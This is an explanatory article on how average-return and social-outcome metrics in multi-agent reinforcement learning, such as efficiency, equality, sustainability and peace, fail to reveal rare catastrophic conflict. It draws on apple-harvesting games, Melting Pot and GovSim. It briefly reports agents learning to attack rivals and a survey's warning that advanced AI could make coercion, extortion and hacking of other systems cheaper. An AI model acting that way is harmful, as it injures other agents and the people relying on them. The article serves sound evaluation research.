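# Why average-return metrics in multi-agent reinforcement learning miss rare catastrophic conflict

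## What do the standard social-dilemma metrics measure?

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several software agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Researchers use it, among other things, to study cooperation, by training agents in social dilemmas, where each agent gains by acting selfishly but all lose if everyone does. They nearly always report the results as averages over many plays of the game. The most common measure is the group's total reward. Researchers may also report how evenly the agents shared the reward, how long a shared resource lasted, or how little the agents attacked one another. These averages work well for problems that recur in every play but poorly for rare ones. A group that cooperates in hundreds of plays and destroys everything in one can have almost the same average as a group that never fights.

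At each time step, a reinforcement learning agent observes part of its environment, chooses an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions, and a learning algorithm keeps adjusting the policy to increase the agent's expected long-run reward. The usual formalism for several agents is the Markov game, which Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023) describe in *A review of cooperation in multi-agent learning* as a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a rule that gives the probability of the next state from the current state and all the agents' actions, and a reward function for each agent. From any one agent's viewpoint, the environment keeps changing because the other agents are learning too. Since each agent has its own rewards, their interests may partly agree and partly conflict, and Du and colleagues call these settings mixed-motive.

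An episode is one run of the environment from its start state to its end, after which the environment resets, undoing any damage the agents did. An agent's return is the sum of its rewards over an episode. The collective return is the sum of all agents' returns, and researchers usually report its mean over episodes.

A sequential social dilemma is a mixed-motive game, played over many steps, in which each agent gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if everyone does. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) defines this formally for any number of players by sorting policies into cooperating and defecting ones and comparing their average payoffs. The average payoff must be higher when everyone cooperates than when everyone defects, and a cooperator must do better among cooperators than among defectors. Agents must also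 have a reason to defect, which can be fear (defectors earn more than cooperators when few others cooperate), greed (defectors earn more when many others cooperate), or both.

### The commons game

The usual metrics come from one such environment, the commons game in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017). Agents, twelve of them in several of the experiments, walk around a two-dimensional grid and collect apples. The chance that an apple regrows on an empty spot at each step depends on how many apples remain within a radius of two squares. It is 10% with more than four, 5% with three or four, 1% with one or two, and zero with none, so a patch that the agents have picked bare stays bare until the episode ends at step 1,000. The group does best if its members hold back, even though each agent does best by picking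 as fast as it can.

Each agent can also fire a "time-out beam" that removes any agent in its path from the game for 25 steps. The beam doesn't directly add or subtract reward, but the target loses the apples it would have collected, and the shooter loses the time it spent chasing and aiming. In earlier laboratory versions, human players could pay a fee to fine each other. Perolat and colleagues thought the time-out was more realistic because it acts inside the game and not only on the scores.

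### Four formulas and one small episode

Expected return measures how well a single agent is doing. Perolat and colleagues argued that no single number can adequately track the state of a system of agents with mixed incentives. Their training runs supported this, since the harvest recovered from a collapse while the agents attacked each other more and more. They proposed four "social outcome metrics" instead.

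Here $N$ is the number of agents, $T$ is the number of steps in an episode, $r_t^i$ is the reward of agent $i$ at step $t$, and $R^i$ is that agent's return. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is in practice an average over the episodes the researchers ran.

Efficiency, also called the utilitarian metric, is the collective return per step:

$$U = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} R^i}{T}\right]$$

Equality is one minus the Gini coefficient, the economists' standard measure of inequality:

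$$E = 1 - \frac{1}{2NC}\sum_{i,j} |R^i - R^j|$$

Here $C$ is the collective return. The double sum adds up the gaps between the returns of every pair of agents, and the fraction in front scales the result by the total. Equal returns give 1. If one agent takes everything, the formula gives $1/N$ rather than 0, so some later researchers replace $N$ with $N-1$ in the denominator, as in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026).

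Sustainability is the average time at which rewards arrive:

$$S = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{t^1 + t^2 + \dots + t^N}{N}\right]$$

Here $t^i = \mathbb{E}[t \mid r_t^i > 0]$ is the mean step at which agent $i$ receives a positive reward. A group that depletes the apples early scores low because it collects all of them near the start.

Peace is the average number of agents in play:

$$P = \mathbb{E}\left[N - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i,t} I(o_t^i)\right]$$

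The term $o_t^i$ is what agent $i$ observes at step $t$, and $I$ equals 1 if the agent is in a time-out and 0 otherwise. The sum runs over all agents and all steps. If no agent fires, or every shot misses, $P$ equals $N$.

In an invented episode with two agents and 100 steps, each apple gives a reward of 1 and agent 1 hits agent 2 once with the beam.

| Agent | Steps at which it collects an apple | Return | Mean step of reward | Steps in time-out |
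|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 | 6 | 35 | 0 |
| 2 | 20, 70 | 2 | 45 | 25 |

Efficiency is (6 + 2)/100 = 0.08 apples per step. For equality, the two returns differ by 4, and the double sum counts that gap once in each order, so E = 1 − 8/(2 × 2 × 8) = 0.75. Sustainability is (35 + 45)/2 = 40, whereas a harvest spread evenly over time would score about 50. Because this metric averages over agents, agent 2's two apples count as much as agent 1's six. Peace is 2 − 25/100 = 1.75 out of 2. In a full-size game, the same hit would take up only 25 of 12,000 agent-steps, or about 0.2%.

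The example so far covers only one episode, so the expectation over episodes has had no effect. When researchers run more episodes, they compute efficiency for each one, such as the 0.08 here, and publish the mean. They do the same for sustainability and peace. (The expectation inside $t^i$ is a separate average over steps within an episode.) The equality formula has no expectation in it, so researchers can either average the scores from each episode or average the returns before applying the formula. Suppose that in the next episode the agents swap roles, so that agent 2 collects six apples and agent 1 collects two. Each episode scores 0.75, and so does the mean of the scores. But if the researchers average the returns first, both agents have 4 and equality is a perfect 1.

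Papers also define efficiency inconsistently, which makes their raw numbers hard to compare. Perolat and colleagues describe it as an average over players, but their formula sums over players and divides by the number of steps. In the example, an average over players gives 4 and the formula gives 0.08. Hughes and colleagues repeat both the wording and the formula, while Du and colleagues use the plain sum, which is 8. These differences don't change which of two groups ranks higher, provided both have the same size and play episodes of the same length.

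A more serious problem arises when no agent collects any reward. Equality is then zero divided by zero, and sustainability is an average over an empty set. The formulas do not specify whether to count such an episode as perfectly equal, count it as zero, or drop it from the mean, so researchers have to decide. Dropping these episodes would exclude exactly those in which a group lost everything.

### What later researchers kept

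Within a year, Hughes and colleagues had dropped the peace metric but kept efficiency, equality and sustainability. They reused the commons game under the name Harvest and added a second environment, Cleanup, in which apples grow only if some agents leave the orchard to clear waste from an aquifer. The letter P now stood for the number of waste cells the agents cleaned in Cleanup, which measures contributions to a public good. They also replaced the time-out with a fine, so a successful shot takes 1 from the shooter's reward and 50 from the target's. Because the fine never removes agents from the game, the old peace metric would have stayed at its maximum however often they fired.

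When agents fine each other, the returns include the losses from fighting. For Harvest, Hughes and colleagues plotted the apples eaten alongside the collective return, and the gap between the curves shows how much the agents lost by punishing each other, which the paper describes as "huge amounts". The equality metric, however, stops making sense once returns can go negative. If one agent has a return of 10 and the other −50, the total is −40, the double sum of absolute differences is 120, and the formula gives 1 + 120/160 = 1.75, although perfect equality scores only 1.

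By 2023, collective return was the only metric the field had settled on. All the mixed-motive work that Du and colleagues reviewed relied on it, but they found little consensus on how to measure cooperation, and most authors invented measures for their own task. Du and colleagues traced sustainability and equality through three later papers, and they do not list peace among the general metrics. The closest measure comes from a study of social norms that tracked how likely agents were to zap one another.

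Large test suites moved further towards a single score. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) contains more than 250 scenarios that place trained agents among partners they have never met. Its primary metric is the mean return of the agents under test. Agapiou and colleagues chose it because many sensible metrics break down in some of the scenarios. Collective return, for example, is always zero in a zero-sum game. They suggest an inequality measure like that of Perolat and colleagues as a secondary metric that users might want to add.

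*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) adapts these metrics for language models. In its simulation, GovSim, a group of models shares a resource, such as a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month every agent privately chooses a catch, the agents then talk, and the remaining stock doubles, up to the limit. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it collapses permanently. Citing Perolat and colleagues' argument that no single metric is enough, the paper reports each agent's total gain, efficiency as a share of the best sustainable harvest, equality based on the Gini coefficient, and the share of actions that take more than the stock can sustain. It replaces the mean time of reward with survival time, the number of months the resource lasts. It has no peace metric, which would have little to measure because the agents can overfish and argue but have no weapon.

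They add the survival rate, which is the proportion of runs in which the resource lasts all twelve months. Unlike the original four metrics, it classes each run as either a survival or a collapse, so each collapse lowers the rate by the same amount however well the other runs went.

The largest recent suite, *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), reports neither equality nor peace, although agents in one of its Harvest maps defend a room by zapping intruders. For each of its nine fast environments, it reports the return and one tailored measure, such as the apples left on the map in the Harvest games or the water tiles cleaned in Clean Up. The tailored measures can also mislead. Guo and colleagues note that the Harvest score stays high when agents collect nothing.

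Other 2026 papers still use peace. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) includes all four metrics in its additional results for a version of Harvest, where peace helps distinguish two methods for encouraging cooperation. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026) also evaluates all four. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) restates the four metrics but describes peace as the degree to which policies show defecting behaviour, which the formula does not measure. An agent that eats the last apple in a patch defects without changing peace, while an agent that guards a patch with its beam so that the apples can regrow lowers it.

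*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Gallego, 2026) is the oddest case because it used peace as feedback but left it out of the main results table, which reports efficiency, equality and sustainability. Two language models wrote programs to control ten agents, and between drafts they received either the mean reward alone or the reward together with all four metrics. In Gathering, an apple-collecting game with a time-out beam, one program written with the metrics divided up the territory and never fired, while one written from reward alone contained a series of combat rules. Efficiency in that game was almost the same under both kinds of feedback (4.59 against 4.58 for one of the models), so peace might well have been the metric that distinguished the programs.

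The same table gives some idea of how little a reader can learn from any one metric alone. A simple learning baseline in Gathering scored 508 on sustainability, slightly above the best program's 503, but harvested about a sixth as much. In Gallego's version of Cleanup, where cleaning and firing both carry a reward penalty, equality averaged −3.06 for one model's first drafts, on a scale whose minimum is supposed to be zero or just above it. Gallego prints the lowest and highest values beside each mean, though the definitions of most of these metrics do not require it.

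### Undersupply and conflict

The standard metrics were developed around one of two ways a group of agents can do badly, the chronic undersupply of a shared good. There are too few apples because nobody cleans the river or everybody picks too fast. No agent gives up reward to hurt another. Each does what increases its own reward, and because the same behavior is rewarded in every episode, the shortfall also occurs in every episode. An average therefore shows it clearly, without the full distribution. When Guo and colleagues trained selfish agents in Clean Up, the mean return was 0, with no spread around it. When the agents shared part of their rewards with one another, it reached 1,780.

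The other way is conflict in which agents destroy value by using up time or resources to make somebody else worse off. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses "conflict" more widely, for any outcome of a mixed-motive interaction that could be improved for someone without making anyone else worse off, which includes overfished lakes as well as wars and lawsuits. This definition suits a survey of risks, since free-riding and destruction are both failures to cooperate, but it is too broad for choosing a metric. Free-riding benefits the free-rider as long as the others put up with it, so it tends to be steady. Destroying things usually harms the destroyer too, and an agent may do it only when something has gone wrong, such as a misjudged bluff or a retaliation that sets off another, so it can be absent from almost every episode and ruinous in the few where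 it occurs.

Threats are the clearest example. Hammond and colleagues list coercion and extortion among the forms of conflict that advanced AI could make cheaper and more common, for instance by hacking another system to limit its resources. A threat that works costs little to carry through, because the target gives in and the threatener never has to act. An executed threat is a conditional threat that failed to change the target's behaviour and was then carried out, at a cost to both sides. The fine in Harvest has the right cost structure, 1 for the shooter and 50 for the target, but a hit is an executed threat only if the prospect of it was meant to deter the target and did not. No count of beam hits can establish that. (The agents of Perolat and colleagues cannot bargain either, as they themselves point out, so any threat between them would have to lie in a pattern of behaviour that the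 others learn to expect.)

Mutual destruction is a conflict outcome in which all parties lose most or all of what they could have had. An executed threat doesn't always go that far. In the commons game, for example, one hit removes the target for 25 of 1,000 steps. If five agents overfish a lake until it is empty, without fighting, they all end up with nothing, but this is undersupply rather than mutual destruction, and the remedy would be restraint in fishing, not a way to settle disputes.

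A catastrophic episode is one in which a harmful event defined in advance occurs. The event of most interest here is mutual destruction, but others can qualify, such as a stock below 5 tons in GovSim. In the commons game, a researcher might choose "at least half the agents are in time-out at once and every return ends below a tenth of its usual level". Any such threshold is partly arbitrary. The researcher needs to set it before running the episodes, because a threshold chosen afterwards can make almost any set of results look safe.

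## What do the metrics show when agents fight?

When agents in the commons game learned to fight, the peace metric fell and the harvest grew. Perolat and colleagues tracked all four metrics through thousands of training episodes on a large open map. Each agent learned separately, using a small neural network to estimate the future reward from each action. Training went through three phases.

The first phase, called naivety, lasted until about episode 900. The agents started by wandering at random and eating whatever apples they ran into. This left plenty to regrow, and efficiency was close to its peak. The agents gained nothing by tagging one another and soon stopped, so peace rose. Some of the rise may come from the training schedule. At first the agents chose every action at random, and one of the eight actions was to fire the beam. Later only 10% of their choices were random. Sustainability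 slowly fell as the agents learned to head for the densest patches.

In the second phase, called "tragedy", the group did worse because its members had become more skilled. Every agent harvested as fast as it could, so the apples had no time to regrow. At the worst point, the apples ran out about halfway through the episode and could not grow back. The agents were collecting less than half as many apples as at the start of training, when they acted at random.

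The third phase, maturity, began around episode 1,500. The agents learned to tag rivals when apples were scarce and eat the apples those rivals would have taken. Over time they did this even when apples were more plentiful, and peace steadily declined. Efficiency and sustainability rose over the same period to slightly above their original levels.

Perolat and colleagues attribute this to the number of agents harvesting at any moment. Each hit takes one harvester out of the game for 25 steps, so frequent tagging leaves fewer agents harvesting and gives the patches time to regrow. A comparison run without the beam supports this explanation. Peace stayed at its maximum because no agent could be removed, but the agents often stripped the map before the episode ended, and sustainability finished considerably lower than in the run with tagging. In another experiment, only one of the twelve agents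 could fire. It took over a small territory, kept the others out and harvested sustainably inside it, while the eleven unarmed agents depleted most of the rest of the map and earned less.

They also tested whether fighting benefited the individual by comparing agents that used the beam (taggers) with agents that didn't, in groups with different numbers of each. After 3,000 episodes of training, taggers earned more than non-taggers whatever the rest of the group did, so tagging was the dominant choice and the only stable outcome was for everyone to tag. But the group's average return was highest with seven non-taggers, which means that some fighting helped the group but individual incentives produced too much of it.

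A drop in peace therefore doesn't prove that the group is worse off. Ranking these training runs by peace alone would have put the one with the emptier orchard first. But the result is from 2017 and used networks with two hidden layers of 32 units each. It also isn't evidence about rare, catastrophic conflict, because the conflict was frequent and mild. The mature agents fought routinely, and each hit made its target lose 25 of 1,000 steps.

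*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi et al., 2017) introduced Gathering, the other apple game with a time-out beam. It measured aggression as the number of times two agents fired, divided by the time both were in play. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired most where apples were slow to return or where a hit removed the rival for a long time. Agents with larger networks also fired more, probably because hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples. Unlike the peace metric, this rate includes shots that miss, but it also doesn't measure the damage the shots cause.

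### One ruined episode

None of these experiments included mutual destruction, so showing how the formulas would score it requires an invented case. Suppose twelve agents play for 1,000 steps, and each collects one apple every 20 steps, or 50 in total, if nobody interferes. Suppose they also have weapons, which the real commons game lacks, that can destroy the apple trees or permanently eliminate other agents.

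| What happens in the episode | Efficiency | Equality | Sustainability | Peace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fighting | 0.600 | 1 | 510 | 12 |
| Two agents tag each other once and lose one apple each | 0.598 | 0.997 | 510 | 11.95 |
| The agents destroy all the trees after step 100 | 0.060 | 1 | 60 | 12 |
| The agents destroy all the trees after step 900 | 0.540 | 1 | 460 | 12 |
| The agents eliminate one another after step 100 | 0.060 | 1 | 60 | 1.2 |
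| The agents eliminate one another after step 900 | 0.540 | 1 | 460 | 10.8 |

Within the single episode, before averaging across episodes, efficiency falls by 90% if the agents destroy the orchard early and by 10% if they destroy it late. Efficiency counts the apples collected, and late destruction leaves little time to lose any. But the drop doesn't show the cause. A group that had picked the map bare by step 100, with five apples each, would have the same efficiency, equality and sustainability as the group that destroyed its orchard.

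Equality is at its maximum of 1 in every ruined episode, since all twelve agents lose the same amount. The only episode that scores below 1 is the skirmish, in which two agents lost a single apple each. The formula depends on how the agents divide the total, not on its size, so dividing every return by ten leaves the score unchanged. Equality does fall when conflict is one-sided. If one agent drives out the other eleven before they collect anything, it drops to 1/12, or about 0.08. Perolat and colleagues observed a milder version on maps with walls, where an agent could hold a region by guarding its entrance. Inequality was higher on those maps than on open ones, and on one of them the first agent to learn this tactic kept its lead permanently.

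If the destruction comes before any agent has eaten an apple, equality is undefined because its denominator is zero. Programmers often avoid this by adding a tiny constant to the denominator, which here would give an equality score of 1 despite the total destruction.

Researchers still use this measure, now with language models as the players. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) tests frontier models in one public-goods game and one shared-resource game, and plots each model's mean return against the Gini coefficient of the returns within a trial. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest return and one of the most even distributions, so the paper concludes that efficiency does not require sacrificing fairness. That conclusion is sensible for these two games, but a trial in which every agent lost all but one apple would also count as perfectly fair, and only the return could show that something had gone wrong.

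Sustainability has a different flaw. It averages only the times at which rewards arrived, so the empty steps after the ruin don't affect it. It still falls in the table because the agents collected their apples early. But if the agents fight for 900 steps without eating and each then picks one apple at step 950, sustainability is 950, almost twice the score of the peaceful episode, even though they harvest 12 apples instead of 600.

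The peace scores are probably the most misleading, given the name. Peace falls only with the number of steps that agents spend knocked out. Two agents who tag each other once miss 50 agent-steps in total, which lowers the score from 12 to 11.95 over a 1,000-step episode. If the agents burn down the whole orchard and nobody is hit, the score stays at 12. If they eliminate one another for good after step 900, the score is 10.8, the same as if every agent took four ordinary hits over the episode and returned to picking apples after each one.

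### What the environments allow

No metric can show an outcome that the environment rules out. In the real commons game, fighting cannot produce any of the outcomes in the last four rows of the table. The beam doesn't affect the apples, which the group can lose permanently only by eating them. A hit doesn't directly reduce reward, and every target returns after 25 steps. In principle, the agents could keep tagging one another until the episode ended, but they would have to stop harvesting while apples regrew around them, so mutual destruction is impossible in practice.

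Leibo and colleagues estimated the payoffs in Gathering by pairing aggressive and peaceful agents. Most settings that counted as social dilemmas were prisoner's dilemmas, in which fighting back beats giving in, so mutual aggression isn't the worst outcome for either agent. Two aggressive agents typically take turns tagging each other, which gives each some time alone with the apples, while a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one gets none. Mutual destruction instead has the structure of the game of Chicken, where both players do worst if neither backs down.

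The fines that Hughes and colleagues used instead of the time-out come closer. If two agents fine each other once, each loses 1 for firing and 50 for being hit, the value of 51 apples. A few such exchanges could wipe out both agents' earnings, and the collective return would show it. But the fines damage only the score. The apples are still there, and both agents can keep eating them.

Melting Pot has a wider range of weapons. In most of its environments where players can attack one another, the effect of an attack wears off, according to the rules given by Agapiou and colleagues.

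| Environment | Effect of an attack | Lasts for the rest of the episode? |
|---|---|---|
| Clean Up | The target leaves the game for 50 steps | No |
| Allelopathic Harvest, a berry-planting game | The first hit freezes the target for 25 steps; a second within 50 steps removes it for 25 and costs it 10 reward | Only the lost reward |
| Predator-Prey | The victim returns 200 steps after a predator eats it | No |
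| Chicken in the Matrix | Two players who both choose "hawk" earn nothing from the encounter and sit out 5 or 50 steps | No |
| Hidden Agenda | An impostor freezes other players; players can also vote one another out | Yes |
| Territory | Two hits remove a player or destroy a wall | Yes |

In Chicken in the Matrix, a conflict can hurt both players, but the loss is small compared with the return for a whole episode. In the two-player version, trained agents usually meet more than 50 times in an episode. If both play "dove" each time, they earn about 3 per meeting, or 150 over 50 meetings. One meeting in which both play "hawk" lowers that to 147, a 2% loss. In Hidden Agenda, removals are permanent, but one team's reward is always the negative of the other's, so the two teams cannot both lose.

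In Territory, players earn reward by painting walls in their own colour. Once the paint dries, each wall yields reward at a rate of 0.01 per step. Two hits from the beam destroy a wall permanently. Two hits on a player remove that player for the rest of the episode, and all of its walls become unclaimed. Agapiou and colleagues point out that the beam does no permanent harm to players in their other environments. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) already includes the rule for the first version of the suite.

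In the variant called Rooms, nine players start in separate rooms, and the easiest policy is for everyone to stay there and paint. A player who breaks through a wall to invade might win a large territory, but the broken wall never yields reward again. According to Agapiou and colleagues, war could then spread because an invader leaves its own room undefended, which makes it rational for a neighbour to move in, leaving the neighbour's room open too. They warn of "significant chaos and deadweight loss on everyone". Of all these environments, Rooms is the best place to look for mutual destruction, and some of its test scenarios seem designed for that. In one, a highly aggressive stranger joins eight of the agents under test. In another, the stranger does nothing, which tests whether its undefended room tempts the agents into a cascade of invasions.

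The main score, the mean return of the agents under test, is less suited to the task because permanent elimination can raise it. In the open version of Territory, one scenario places a single test agent among eight players who never move. Agapiou and colleagues say it is rational for the agent to claim a very large share of the walls, or even all of them if it shot its potential competitors at the start. The agent could therefore permanently remove all eight players and earn one of the best scores on the test. Agapiou and colleagues suggest the mean return of the other players as a secondary measure of harm. This would be useful in many scenarios but not in this one, because players who never move earn nothing whether or not they are in the game. The old peace metric would do better here, falling from 9 to little more than 1.

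An environment can also allow destruction that the peace metric would miss. In Melting Pot's Externality Mushrooms, a player that eats an orange mushroom loses 0.1 reward, and each red mushroom on the map then has a 25% chance of disappearing. This is sabotage without any shooting, although the red mushrooms can grow back.

Newer suites do not always keep the environments where damage lasts. Guo and colleagues took most of their nine environments from Melting Pot, but they do not include Territory. In the walled Harvest maps, agents can zap intruders, but the intruders respawn.

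### The case for the metrics

It is reasonable to object that these metrics should not be faulted for missing rare catastrophic conflict, since they were not designed to detect it. Perolat and colleagues built them to describe a commons problem, and they worked for that purpose. Efficiency was about the same at the start of training as in the mature phase, so a researcher who tracked only the harvest might have concluded that the group had ended up where it began. The Peace metric distinguished the two phases. Early on, the apples lasted because the agents were clumsy, and later they lasted because the agents kept knocking one another out of the game. Perolat and colleagues argue that they could not have detected such changes without the social metrics and their other analyses, and their results support this.

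Gallego gives a newer, similar example from Cleanup, where a group can earn too little because too few agents clean the river or because too many do. The total reward can be identical in both cases, which he calls "feedback aliasing". The other metrics distinguish the two failures, since too little cleaning lowers sustainability, while too much lowers equality because the agents who clean earn less than those who eat. When Gemini 3.1 Pro received these metrics along with the reward, its programs reached an efficiency of 2.75, compared with 1.79 with the reward alone.

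Both successes involve problems that show up in ordinary episodes, and in both the researchers could check what the numbers meant by removing the beam or reading the programs. The defence of these metrics is weaker when someone uses them to judge whether agents are likely to ruin one another. The Peace metric comes closest to measuring that, but in the experiment that introduced it, a lower score went with a better harvest. A researcher who wants to know about mutual destruction has to choose an environment where it can happen and record what the agents destroyed as well as how long they were out of play.

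## How does a rare catastrophe disappear from a mean?

A rare catastrophe can barely lower the mean collective return, even when the environment lets agents ruin one another and the return counts all the damage. In a hypothetical comparison, system A earns a collective return of 97 in every episode, while system B earns 100 in 99% of episodes and 0 in the other 1%, in which its agents fight until nobody has anything left. B's mean is 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 0 = 99, so B ranks above A on mean collective return despite these fights.

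| Statistic over episodes | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 97 | 99 |
| Median | 97 | 100 |
| Interquartile range | 0 | 0 |
| Standard deviation | 0 | 9.95 |
| Lowest return | 97 | 0 |

B looks even better by its median than by its mean, because more than half of its episodes return 100. The interquartile range, the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles, is zero for both systems, so a researcher who used it to report spread would present them as equally steady. The standard deviation does differ, but a reader can't tell from it whether any episodes ended in ruin. A system that returned 89 in half its episodes and 109 in the other half would also have a mean of 99, with a standard deviation of 10, and would never come near ruin. The lowest return does show B's failure, but only if the tested episodes include a ruined one.

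The equality and peace metrics hardly help to reveal the ruined episodes. Equality is undefined in those episodes, so a researcher who drops them will report a perfect score if B's agents share equally in all the others. Peace falls by at most 1%, even if every agent is knocked out for the whole of each ruined episode.

### How far the mean falls

Let $p$ be the catastrophe rate, $R_n$ the average collective return in normal episodes and $R_c$ the average in catastrophic ones. The overall mean weights each by how often it occurs:

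$$\bar{R} = (1-p)R_n + pR_c = R_n - p(R_n - R_c)$$

The mean therefore falls by the catastrophe's probability times the gap between a normal and a catastrophic return. This is exact however much the returns vary within each kind of episode, since only the two averages enter the formula. Dividing by $R_n$ (assumed positive) gives the fall as a share of the normal return:

$$\frac{R_n - \bar{R}}{R_n} = p\left(1 - \frac{R_c}{R_n}\right)$$

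If returns cannot go below zero, the bracket is at most 1, and a catastrophe with probability $p$ can lower the mean by at most a fraction $p$. B's catastrophe rate is 1%, so its mean falls by at most 1%. B would stay ahead of A until its catastrophe rate reached 3%, so it could have a catastrophe once in 34 episodes and still rank first. A war that breaks out late lowers the mean even less. If the agents have already collected 90% of the usual harvest when they destroy everything, a 1% catastrophe rate lowers the mean by 0.1%.

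The rarer an event is, the more negative its return must be for a reader to notice it in the mean. The next table shows the return needed to lower the mean by 5%.

| Catastrophe rate | Catastrophic return needed, as a multiple of the normal return |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0 |
| 1% | −4 |
| 0.1% | −49 |
| 0.01% | −499 |

Few social-dilemma environments come close to the values in the last two rows. Fines in Harvest can make returns negative, but if twelve agents normally collect 50 apples each, every agent would have to hit and be hit about 49 times in an episode to bring the total return down to −49 times its usual level. A designer could add a much larger penalty to the rewards, but deciding how large the penalty for ruin should be is a separate problem.

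Experimenters also limit the loss when they cap the length of an episode. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which a single agent has to drive an underpowered car out of a valley. Early versions let the agent keep trying, and its first attempt typically took a few thousand steps. A later version stopped every attempt after 200. When Patterson and colleagues ran one algorithm with limits of 200, 500 and 10,000 steps, the short limits raised its average score and concealed much of the variation between runs, because they capped how much a badly stuck agent could lose.

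### Groups with the same mean

Suppose a steady group earns 95 in every episode, while a volatile group earns 100 in 95% of episodes and destroys itself in the other 5%, earning 0. Both have a mean return of 95, so designers can't tell from the mean which kind of group they have. If the group is steady but always falls slightly short, they might look for ways to get more apples picked. The volatile group already harvests well, so its designers need to find out what starts the fights.

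This stops mattering only if the return captures everything anybody cares about and the agents will play a great many episodes that don't affect one another. Both groups will then bring in about 95,000 over a thousand episodes, and there is no reason to prefer either. The mean is the right criterion for someone who only wants the total, but researchers often use it to describe what happens in an episode, which it does poorly.

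The mean describes chronic undersupply well because undersupply recurs in every episode, so a few episodes are enough to estimate it. *OpenSocialJax* ran each language model through only three episodes of five trials per environment. In its version of Harvest, every team eventually used up the apples, so even this small sample was enough to reveal the problem.

A mean can also fall where few results lie. In *Let's Play Again*, Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019) trained agents on Atari video games, using ten random seeds for each combination of game and algorithm, then had each agent play 100 games. On Q\*bert, one algorithm's scores formed two clusters, and the reported mean of 2,425 was among the least common scores. Patterson and colleagues found something similar across training runs when they trained 1,000 agents on Mountain Car with DQN, a widely used algorithm that estimates the value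 of each action with a neural network. Most agents scored around −450 and a few around −250, while the average was about −425.

In both of those cases, anyone who plots the data will immediately see that the mean is unrepresentative. B's mean of 99 is more deceptive. That score never occurs either, but it is so close to 100, the score that nearly always occurs, that it gives researchers no reason to look further.

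### Averages of averages

Researchers usually average their results several more times before publishing them. Each round has a sensible purpose, but most make a rare catastrophe harder to find.

Averaging over agents dilutes a catastrophe unless it ruins all of them. If one agent in five loses everything in 1% of episodes, the mean return per agent falls by 0.2%. *OpenSocialJax* averages the returns of the five agents on a team before it averages over seeds. The shaded bands around its curves are the standard deviation between seeds, so they show how much teams differed from one sampled environment to another, but not whether one agent on a team received nothing.

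Because learning depends on chance, researchers also train the same algorithm several times from scratch, with a different random seed each time, and score each run. In the main case study of *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021), a run's score on one game is its average return over 100 evaluation episodes. If every training run produced a copy of System B, individual episodes would return either 0 or 100, but about 98% of the run scores would lie between 97 and 100. The standard deviation would shrink from 9.95 between episodes to about 1 between runs. Averaging ten such runs would leave a standard error of about 0.3, and error bars that small would make B look extremely dependable.

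Error bars of that kind measure how precisely the researchers know the mean, but people easily mistake them for the range of outcomes, a difference Patterson and colleagues stress. A confidence interval around the mean shrinks towards zero width as runs accumulate, while a tolerance interval does not, because it is meant to contain a stated share of all outcomes. Even a tolerance interval that covers 90% of outcomes can leave out an event as rare as B's. In Breakout, Clary and colleagues report a mean score of 209.3 with a standard error of 3.2 for one algorithm, though its scores covered almost the full range possible on the first level. If that standard error covers all 1,000 games, the standard deviation was about 100.

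Variation between training runs also has different causes from variation between episodes of one trained agent. Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019) measure the two separately in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*. They measure spread with the interquartile range, which would score B as perfectly consistent. They know this range cuts off the tails, so they pair it with CVaR, the average over the worst share of outcomes.

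Many papers report less than this. *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 75 papers on cooperative multi-agent learning published between 2016 and 2022. About half combined their results with a mean and 19% with a median, while more than a quarter didn't specify their method. A third gave no measure of uncertainty. *How much can change in a year?* (Singh, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2023) added 29 papers from the rest of 2022 and found the share with no measure of uncertainty almost unchanged, at 31%. These surveys cover games in which the agents share a goal, so they are only indirect evidence about work on social dilemmas.

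Smoothing flattens sudden drops in learning curves, the plots of return against training time. *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a single-agent study, discards the top and bottom quarters of the runs at each step, averages the rest, and then smooths both the curve and its confidence band with a rolling mean over 50 steps. If a curve stood at 100 and fell to 0 at one point, a 50-point rolling mean would show a dip only to 98. If only one run in ten had collapsed, the trimming would already have removed it. Chan and colleagues also recommend smoothing before comparing runs, but they measure the sharpest drops within a run separately, so that information is not lost.

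The way researchers choose which agents to test can also hide rare wars. Gorsane and colleagues propose a standard procedure in which researchers pause training every 10,000 steps, run 32 test episodes, and later pick the best set of policies. With agents like B's, a checkpoint with 32 peaceful episodes averages 100, while an identical one with a single war averages 96.9, so researchers would tend to pick the lucky one. The procedure partly corrects this by running 320 more episodes with the chosen policies, in which B would ruin itself about three times, but it then reduces the 320 returns to a mean.

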